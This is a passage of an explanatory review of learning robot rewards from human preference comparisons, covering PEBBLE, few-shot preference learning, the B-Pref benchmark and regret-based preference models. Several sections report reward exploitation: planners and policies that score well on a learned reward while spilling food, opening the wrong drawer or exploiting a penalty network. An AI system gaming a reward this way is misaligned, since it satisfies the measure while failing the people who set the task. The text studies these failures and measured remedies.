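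Wrong answers made exploitation worse without making it easier to detect. In one feeding experiment, the simulated expert got about 3% of the answers wrong. Tien and colleagues measured the distance between the learned reward and the true one, where 0 means equivalent. On the training runs, the reward fitted to imperfect answers was closer to the true reward (0.136) than the one fitted to perfect answers (0.165). On the behaviour that the policies reached during training, the reward fitted to imperfect answers was farther from the true reward (0.164 against 0.130).

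They also tested a reward network that received only the spoon's position, although the simulated expert's answers depended on whether the food reached the patient's mouth. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. It succeeded in 4% of runs, compared with 97% when the network received all the relevant information. (The 97% is higher than the 60% in the main test, possibly because of a larger network.) A policy with the same limited input succeeded in 99% of runs when it trained on the true reward, so the policy did not need information about the food as long as the reward accounted for it.

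The Cheetah, one of the 2017 robots, was an exception. With 7,140 comparisons or more, its learned reward no longer scored the worse policy higher. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the simple true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed, one of the network's inputs. Several of the other 2017 robot tasks also rewarded little more than movement in one direction, which may partly explain why Christiano and colleagues succeeded with only 700 answers.

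### Staying inside the recorded data

If the trouble starts when the policy leaves the judged behaviour, one precaution is to keep it close to that behaviour. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy only on recorded runs, without letting it try anything new, and most such algorithms keep the policy close to the recorded actions. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) combined this approach with learning a reward from preferences. Their program picks pairs of clips from the recordings, asks which clip in each pair is preferred, fits a reward to the answers, applies that reward to every recorded step and trains a policy on the result.

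Before testing the method, the researchers checked whether training on the standard datasets required a reward. They replaced every reward with zero, or with the dataset's average reward, and trained policies as usual.

| Dataset | True reward | Average reward everywhere | Zero everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze (medium) | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 |
| Cheetah (medium-replay) | 4,138 | 3,935 | 3,830 |
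| Hopper (medium-replay) | 1,046 | 1,127 | 955 |

On 12 of the 17 datasets, using the best uninformative alternative caused a loss of less than 20% on the study's measure. With zero reward everywhere, the algorithm imitates the recorded actions, which is enough if those actions were good. The algorithm's caution limits exploitation of the learned reward, but it also hides errors, because a policy can score well on such a dataset even when the reward is badly wrong.

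Shin and colleagues therefore concentrated on recordings with random or varied behaviour, where the reward made a difference. Agents in two maze tasks, trained with 15 comparisons or fewer, reached 94% and 86% of the performance achieved with the true reward when the pairs compared were ones on which several reward networks disagreed, and 78% and 72% when the pairs were random. In a traffic task, random pairs gave better results.

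They also showed that a program can learn behaviour from a fixed set of recordings even if no single recording shows it in full. From 1,000 random cart-pole runs of 200 steps each, the program learned to keep the pole balanced and in view for 111 steps on average, compared with 23 in the recordings. With different preferences, it learned from the same runs to swing the pole round in circles. In a pilot study, all six participants taught a simulated agent to circle a maze. When the data are varied, a wrong preference model can still lead the policy to combine the wrong parts of the recordings.

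### Harder search and the wrong drawer

Some newer robots do not train a policy on the learned reward. They use it to search for good actions while they operate. In Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, a planner starts from a policy that imitates recorded behaviour and adds random changes to its next 20 actions. It simulates 256 such plans, scores each with the learned reward and gives it a weight proportional to

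exp(score / λ)

The robot carries out the first action of the weighted average and then plans again. A small λ concentrates the weight on the top-scoring plans, so the planner optimizes the score more strongly. The researchers let the planner use the true simulator so that poor predictions of the robot's movements could not explain a failure.

Harder search reduced the Cheetah's true return from 480 to 262 when the planner used a reward fitted to 2,000 comparisons by crowd workers. When the planner used the true reward, harder search raised the return from 884 to 980. The Hopper's return dropped even with the true reward, because the robot tended to fall beyond the 20 steps that the planner considered, so its losses are weaker evidence of exploitation.

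The clearest failure involved a robot arm that had to open a drawer. One of the researchers compared 300 pairs of clips without knowing the correct answers. Excluding the pairs he called ties or undecidable, he agreed with the true ranking 97.6% of the time. The arm opened the drawer in all 20 runs with gentle search but in none with hard search, although the imitating policy had succeeded in 10 out of 10 without any search. The reward was inaccurate for the unusual plans the search selected, even though the answers about recorded clips were accurate.

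A robot can also exploit a learned reward while its success rate rises. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet using Robometer, a general-purpose reward model that scores camera images against a written instruction. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but there was also a 10.9-point rise in the share of runs in which the arm failed and opened the upper drawer. With a task-completion signal from the simulator, the success rate rose by 13.9 points and the share of wrong-drawer failures hardly changed.

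Robometer distinguished successes from failures well overall, because most failures accomplished nothing and scored low, but it barely distinguished the right drawer from the wrong one. Cautious training usually reweights outcomes much as Wirth and colleagues' 2016 method reweighted actions, so each new probability is proportional to the old one times exp(reward / β). The example below uses β = 0.5, starting rates close to the real ones, and invented scores.

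| Outcome | Share before training | Score | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 17% | 0.7 | 32% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.6 | 21% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.2 | 47% |

Choosing the wrong drawer becomes more common even though it scores lower than choosing the right one, because it scores higher than the failures it replaces. Luo and colleagues used this reasoning to predict, before training, which of three block arrangements would lead an arm to stack the wrong block. The rate of stacking the wrong block rose from 20% to 69% in the arrangement they picked and did not rise in the other two.

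Reward models that read instructions have other weaknesses. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) concerns models that give the same run contradictory rewards when someone rewords the instruction.

### Remedies that researchers measured

Continued feedback worked in Atari, but it failed when Tien and colleagues tried a version of it. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten runs from the latest policy, had the simulated expert compare them with each other and with the older runs, and updated both the reward and the policy. The reward still predicted the expert's answers well, but the policy still performed badly. They call the experiment preliminary. It may have failed because the network could not learn from comparisons of whole runs which movements were at fault.

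They also tried subtracting a penalty for behaviour unlike the training runs. A second network, trained in advance, estimated how unfamiliar each step was. The penalty did not help at any of the four strengths they tried. The policy learned to exploit the second network too, and performance got worse.

Bakshi and Bose derived a limit on how hard a planner can safely search. Suppose it gives equal weight to the best k of N plans. The distance it has moved from treating all plans alike is

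s = √(N/k − 1)

If the errors in the scores have a standard deviation of σ across the plans, the planner can guarantee a gain equal to the predicted gain minus σs. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the scores of 256 plans are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The best plan scores about 2.8 above the average, but s is 16, so the guarantee is 2.8 − 8, or −5.2. If the planner searches less hard and settles for the best 64 plans, the predicted gain falls to 1.27, but s falls to 1.73, so the guarantee rises to 1.27 − 0.87, or +0.4.

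Their rule chooses the weights with the highest guarantee and searches only if a gain is certain. It estimates σ from 100 pairs of the planner's own plans, which a program ranked by true return. On the drawer task and one other, the rule kept 86% to 94% of the imitating policy's return. It was the safest adjustment they tested, but the robot would still have done slightly better on these two tasks without planning. The rule also cannot detect a bias that the reward shares with whoever ranks the pairs. Collecting preferences on the planner's own trajectories helped more than any of the adjustments, which supports Christiano and colleagues' 2017 conclusion.

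Luo and colleagues re-rendered each run for the reward model with every object that the instruction did not name back in its original position, so opening the wrong drawer no longer looked like progress. They trained policies in simulation and then ran them on a physical Franka arm, with 120 trials for each row of the table.

| Training | Right drawer opened | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
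| None beyond the initial policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Robometer with re-rendered images | 18.3% | 10.8% |
| Simulator's completion signal | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Re-rendering removed most of the increase in wrong-drawer failures without reducing success, although the 13.3-point difference between the two versions of Robometer has a margin of error of 10 points. The method needs no extra human answers, but it needs a way to redraw the scene with objects moved. A simulator can do this easily, but a robot that learns from a real camera would need a detailed model of its surroundings.

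## Later tests of the method on robots, 2018 to 2026

Reward exploitation was one of several open questions about the 2017 system. Christiano and colleagues had also assumed that it was practical for a person to give enough answers, that a program could replace the person in most experiments, and that people prefer the clip with the higher sum of rewards. Later researchers tested all three assumptions, mostly in simulation.

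### Exploring before the first question

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) changed two features of the 2017 system. First, that system collected a quarter of its comparisons from clips of an untrained policy. The robot twitches or falls over in such clips, so a person conveys very little by comparing them. Second, it used the robot's experience inefficiently, because TRPO learns only from the current policy's trajectories and then discards them.

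In PEBBLE, the robot explores for 10,000 steps before anyone answers a query. During this phase, it earns a reward for reaching unfamiliar states:

exploration reward = log ‖s − sₖ‖

Here, s is the current state and sₖ is its k-th nearest neighbour among all the states stored so far. The reward is 0.69 if that neighbour is at a distance of 2, and −2.30 if it is at a distance of 0.1. The policy learns to move away from states it has already visited often, so the first clips show a range of movements. Akrour and colleagues had used a novelty bonus in 2011, but theirs applied to whole policies and was weighed against the expert's rankings, whereas PEBBLE stops using its bonus when the questions begin.

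The robot learns with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that stores every step in a buffer and trains on the buffer repeatedly. The stored rewards become outdated when the reward network changes. For example, the network might at first give 0.8 to a step in which the robot leans forward, then 0.1 after another hundred human answers, but the policy would go on learning from the 0.8 in the buffer. PEBBLE therefore recomputes the reward of every stored step whenever the reward network changes. This relabelling requires no extra human answers, but Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024), in *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, call the computing time it takes the method's main limitation.

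On a simulated four-legged robot with 1,400 answers, relabelling improved performance significantly, and exploring first improved it further.

### From 50 answers to 50,000

The number of answers depended heavily on the task.

| Task | Who answered | Queries allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Walking or running, three simulated robots | A program | 400 to 1,400 |
| Closing a drawer, opening a window, opening a door, pressing a button | A program | 2,500 to 10,000 |
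| Opening a drawer, sweeping an object into place | A program | 25,000 or 50,000 |
| Swinging a pole round on a cart | The researchers | 50 |
| Hopper backflip | The researchers | 50 |
| Waving one leg of a four-legged robot | The researchers | 200 |

With 1,400 answers, the walking and running robots did as well as robots trained with SAC on the true reward. Lee and colleagues compared PEBBLE with a version of the 2017 system that they had rebuilt with a newer learning algorithm. PEBBLE did better than this version, which fell short of its own benchmark even with more answers. Christiano and colleagues had collected half as many answers as PEBBLE's 1,400 from people for each robot task, though the two groups used different versions of the tasks.

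The manipulation tasks required many more answers. At the 3 to 5 seconds per answer that people needed in 2017, 10,000 answers would take 8 to 14 hours and 50,000 would take 42 to 69 hours, for a single task. A program, not a person, gave the answers.

The experiments with people appear to have needed far fewer answers. A backflip took 50, compared with 900 in 2017. In another experiment, a two-legged robot trained on the benchmark's own reward earned the maximum score while walking on one leg, and with 200 human answers it learned to walk on both. But the researchers gave the answers themselves, and they published pictures and videos of the new behaviours instead of a measure of success. The results show that a practised trainer can produce a recognisable behaviour with few answers, but not how many answers it takes to make a behaviour reliable, which the manipulation tasks measured.

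### Borrowing answers from other tasks

In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) tried to reduce the number of answers people had to give by starting with a reward network already trained on related tasks. For example, a robot that has learned to open drawers and windows should need fewer answers to learn to open a door.

Training one network on all the earlier tasks at once would not be enough. If one task rewards pushing a block to the left and another rewards pushing it to the right, a single network may end up rewarding neither. Hejna and Sadigh used an existing method called model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, which looks for starting weights that are easy to adapt. With ψ as the weights and Dᵢ as the answers for earlier task i, the program minimises

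Σ L(ψ − α∇L(ψ, Dᵢ), Dᵢ)

L is the usual penalty for bad predictions. The expression inside the brackets gives the weights after one training step on task i, so the program scores the starting weights by how well the network predicts after that step. For the two block tasks, good starting weights would be an equally short step from "left is better" and "right is better".

When a new task begins, the program collects answers to a few questions, adapts the network to them, and trains the policy. Each time more answers arrive, it resets the network to its starting weights and adapts it again to all the answers so far. A version that continued training from the latest weights did worse.

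Hejna and Sadigh tested this on six simulated manipulation tasks. A program answered 200 to 2,500 queries per task, about a twentieth of PEBBLE's largest query budgets. The robot solved almost all the tasks nearly every time, and it matched a robot given the true reward on every task except button pressing. PEBBLE learned nothing useful from so few answers.

The saving applies only to the new task. The network had first learned from 10 earlier tasks with 25 variations each and 6,000 answers per variation, or 1.5 million answers in all. A program computed these answers from reward functions that engineers had already written. The method is worthwhile for a robot that will learn many similar tasks, but someone has to provide rewards for the first ten. Hejna and Sadigh expect that starting from scratch would work better for a task very unlike the earlier ones.

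The lower numbers made it practical to ask a person. One user, who knew the method and the tasks, gave 36 answers to teach a simulated point to reach a goal, 48 for a simple arm, 64 for closing a window and 100 for closing a door. Sessions lasted from about 22 minutes to an hour, during which the user trained four policies side by side. With the same number of answers, PEBBLE failed completely at closing the window. It made some progress with the door, probably because a robot can shut one by slamming its arm into it.

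Hejna and Sadigh present learning manipulation from real human feedback as an advance on earlier work. The claim is fair for deep networks that start without features designed for the task. Daniel and colleagues' robot hand had already learned to lift a box from as few as six human ratings in 2014, but its reward model used only fingertip forces as input.

### Four goals for a physical arm

The same study included a test on a physical robot arm, the Franka Panda. The arm had to move its gripper, or push a block 5 centimetres wide, to a point whose location it was not given. The policies trained in simulation, with up to 200 queries for reaching and 2,000 for pushing, and then controlled the real arm. A program probably answered these queries too, because the Franka tasks are not among the four experiments that Hejna and Sadigh list as using human answers.

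| Task | Average final error, few-shot method | Average final error, PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching, first goal | 6.1 cm | 10.5 cm |
| Reaching, second goal | 5.6 cm | 12.9 cm |
| Pushing, first goal | 18.8 cm | 28.0 cm |
| Pushing, second goal | 5.6 cm | 17.3 cm |

The few-shot method was more accurate every time, but all eight averages missed Hejna and Sadigh's limits for success, which were 2.5 centimetres from the goal for a reach and 5 for a push. Results for the first pushing goal varied by 17.5 centimetres around the average. Some of the error must come from differences between the simulator and the real table. For instance, the cameras probably located the block better on one side than on the other. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about which method is better than about whether a physical robot can learn precise work this way.

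The method is also hard to call efficient when it needs 200 answers to get an arm to a point in space. An engineer could write the reward for this task in one line, as the researchers did to measure the error.

### Simulated experts with built-in faults

Nearly all these figures come from programs that always prefer the clip with the higher true reward. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark to find out what happens when the answers are less tidy. Their simulated expert follows a version of the Bradley-Terry model:

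P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(βG₁) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂))

G = Σ γ^(H−t) rₜ

H is the number of steps in a clip and rₜ is the true reward at step t. A large β makes the expert almost always choose the clip with the higher G, while a β of 0 makes it choose at random. With γ below 1, early steps count less than late ones, as they might for a person who mostly remembers the end of a clip. Changing one setting at a time gives five imperfect experts to compare with the perfect one.

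| Simulated expert | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Perfect | Always picks the clip with the higher true reward |
| Stochastic | Picks at random according to the formula, with β = 1 |
| Mistaken | Picks the better clip, then reverses 10% of its answers |
| Short-sighted | Uses γ = 0.9, so late steps count most |
| Skipping | Gives no answer if both clips score poorly |
| Undecided | Declares a tie if the two scores are close |

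In a 50-step clip of a walking robot, the short-sighted expert gives the first step about 0.6% as much weight as the last. The limits for "poorly" and "close" rise as the robot improves. If a typical clip by the current policy earns 30 points, both limits are 3, so the skipping expert ignores pairs in which both clips earn less than 3 points, and the undecided expert declares a tie when the two clips differ by less than 3.

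Lee and colleagues trained two simulated walking robots and two simulated arms with each expert, using PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 system. They ran each combination ten times. Both systems often performed poorly with the stochastic and mistaken experts, which give wrong answers, but coped well with the experts that skip queries or declare ties. On the four-legged robot, the hardest of the walking tasks, the skipping and tying experts were even more useful than the perfect one. The perfect expert has to choose between clips even when they are nearly equal, so the reward network is trained to treat a difference of 0.1 points the same way as a difference of 20.

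The paper plots the losses but gives no percentages. Abdelkareem and colleagues interpret them as a significant decline once the expert starts to make errors, and conclude that both systems do well only with an expert who makes none.

Lee and colleagues also tried a remedy from the 2017 work. They trained the network as if each answer were only 95% certain, and found that this barely helped when 10% of the answers were reversed. Their correction differs from the one Christiano and colleagues used, so the result is weaker evidence against the 2017 method than it appears. Under the 2017 formula, the penalty for a contrary answer never exceeds about 3. With 95% certainty as the target, the penalty for a contrary answer at a predicted gap of 10 is still 0.95 × 10, or 9.5, so one bad answer can affect the network almost as strongly as it would without the correction.

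### How people's mistakes differ

B-Pref shows that a perfect simulated expert makes learning look easier than it would be with a fallible one. Lee and colleagues chose the error rates instead of measuring them, so B-Pref does not show how fallible people are. They also tested each fault separately, though a tired person might be short-sighted, careless and undecided at once.

Hejna and Sadigh collected a little evidence on this from four users, who each gave 48 answers to train the simple simulated arm. Three were new to the study but familiar with robot learning. The few-shot method performed well when a user agreed with the true reward at least 75% of the time, and got worse below that. In B-Pref, getting just 10% of answers wrong did serious harm, but the arm was an easier task and the errors were probably of a different kind. The mistaken expert in B-Pref reverses obvious answers as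 often as close ones, while people mostly get the close ones wrong, which misleads the network less.

People also struggled with some queries, a problem that does not appear when a perfect program answers them. The few-shot method, like the 2017 system, picks pairs of clips on which several reward networks disagree, and these pairs often looked identical to users. In one pair, the arm positions differed only slightly at the joints. Hejna and Sadigh let users skip such pairs and chose half the queries in the window and door tasks at random. Users found the few-shot method's questions in these tasks easier than PEBBLE's because the few-shot method's robot was already touching the objects.

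Akrour noted in his 2024 talk that research had mostly used simulated users and that deep methods needed 500 or more answers, which he called an unrealistic number to ask for. He also objected that when several contractors shared the work of answering in the 2017 study, the robot could not learn what any one of them wanted, although personal taste is one of the main reasons to ask people.

Akrour's figure of 500 is too high for some of the cases above, such as closing a window, which took 64 answers, and too low for others. The cases that took few answers either used a large store of earlier answers or aimed at a behaviour whose quality nobody measured.

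### What people compare

Most of these systems assume that a person prefers the clip with the higher sum of rewards, apart from some random error. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that this sum is the wrong quantity for predicting preferences. In the mountain car task, every step has a reward of −1, so any two ten-step clips that stop short of the goal have a sum of −10. If one car is gathering speed for the climb and the other is standing still, most people would readily choose the first, but the model predicts that they are equally likely to choose either.

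Knox and colleagues propose that people judge regret, the amount by which a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. If the outcome of each action is certain, then

regret = V*(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V*(end))

where V* is the value of a state if the agent acts in the best way from then on. A clip with no mistakes has a regret of 0. The probability of preferring a clip follows the same formula as before, with minus the regret in place of the sum of rewards.

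One of their examples compares two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In clip A, the car starts in a safe position and ends just short of the wall, moving too fast to stop. In clip B, the car starts close to a crash and escapes with a scrape.

| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the starting state | 0 | −5 |
| Sum of rewards in the clip | 0 | −5 |
| Value of the final state | −100 | 0 |
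| Regret | 0 − (0 − 100) = 100 | −5 − (−5 + 0) = 0 |

Clip A has the higher sum because the crash comes after the clip ends. The usual model gives clip A a 99.3% chance of being preferred. Under the regret model, a person almost certainly prefers clip B, in which the driver did everything right.

When chance affects the outcome, Knox and colleagues instead add up V*(s) − Q*(s, a) over the steps, where Q* is the expected return of an action followed by the best behaviour. By this measure, buying a lottery ticket is a bad choice even if the ticket wins. Whether people judge by reward or regret also affects what their comparisons can reveal. Suppose a safe action earns 0, and a risky one has an even chance of winning 11 points or losing 10. The risky action is better, because it is worth 0.5 on average. If the prize is only 9, the risky action is worth −0.5 and the safe one is better. A person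 who compares outcomes by their rewards and never errs will rank winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so the answers cannot show which action is best. A person who judges by regret prefers the risky action in the first case and the safe one in the second, whatever the outcome.

Knox and colleagues proved that, with unlimited comparisons based on regret, a program can always find a reward that leads to the same best policies as the true one. Comparisons based on summed reward do not guarantee this. For example, they cannot distinguish a reward of −1 per step from +1 per step, whereas comparisons based on regret can, because the two rewards make different behaviour best. Knox and colleagues suggest that this limitation of summed reward may partly explain why researchers commonly make all runs the same length.

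The two models agree if both clips start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. Comparisons of whole runs from a fixed start, including some from 2011 and 2012, therefore avoid the problem. The difference between the models became important when researchers began showing people short clips from different parts of a run.

### 1,812 answers about a delivery van

To see which model fits people better, Knox and colleagues recruited participants online and taught them a simple game. A van moves around a grid of 100 squares. It earns 50 dollars for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. Any other move costs up to 3 dollars, depending on the road surface, coins and roadblocks. A coin can at best cancel the cost of the road. The participants first drove the van, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. The researchers removed people who had misunderstood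 the game or who preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 answers from 50 people.

The regret model predicted these answers better than the sum of rewards did, and it produced rewards that led to better driving. Knox and colleagues had collected a second batch of comparisons only to help the sum-of-rewards model, because without that batch its policies did worse than driving at random.

This is good evidence that people look beyond the rewards inside a clip, but weaker evidence that they judge by regret in general, because the participants had learned the rewards in advance, in dollars, on a map small enough to see all at once. To judge by regret, people must recognise the best behaviour, or something close to it, and a novice watching a robot with a dozen joints may be unable to do that. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this and made the game hard enough that people would sometimes get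 it wrong.

Instructions can probably shift people from one way of judging to the other. As Akrour points out, the contractors in 2017 were told to judge the actions in a clip and not the agent's situation, such as how many lives it had left in a game. An instruction like this discourages people from giving credit for a lucky starting position, which would be a mistake under both models if the position alone decided the answer. It doesn't specify whether they should consider where the clip leads.

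The regret model is also harder to use. Adding up rewards over a clip takes almost no computation, but regret depends on the best possible behaviour under each reward the program considers, and finding that behaviour is itself a reinforcement learning problem. Knox and colleagues approximated regret in their learning experiments. This is manageable on a grid of 100 squares but would be much more demanding for a walking robot.

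### What later systems kept

PEBBLE and the few-shot method both kept the core of the 2017 design. They collect preferences between pairs of short clips, fit a neural network to those preferences with the Bradley-Terry formula, and keep collecting more while the policy improves. Both also use three reward networks, as in 2017. Lee and colleagues confirmed that clips of several steps are more informative than single steps.

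Other details of the 2017 system turned out to matter less. In B-Pref, asking most of the questions early was not much better than asking at a steady rate. Choosing uncertain pairs helped on the four-legged robot, but in the PEBBLE experiments it made little difference on easier tasks. Akrour considers this way of choosing too exploratory, because a robot doesn't need an accurate reward for behaviour it will never use. He cites a 2024 method by Hu and colleagues that uses only one reward network and picks random pairs from the robot's most recent runs. It outperformed the methods they compared it with, though Akrour suspects people would find such similar runs hard to rank.

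Two of the robot experiments from 2025 and 2026 described earlier also tested substitutes for human answers. Kim and colleagues' handover robot started from recorded handovers between people, and Luo and colleagues trained their arm on Robometer's scores. A ready-made reward model like Robometer makes it unnecessary to ask a person about each new task, but without corrected images it also led the arm to open the wrong drawer more often.
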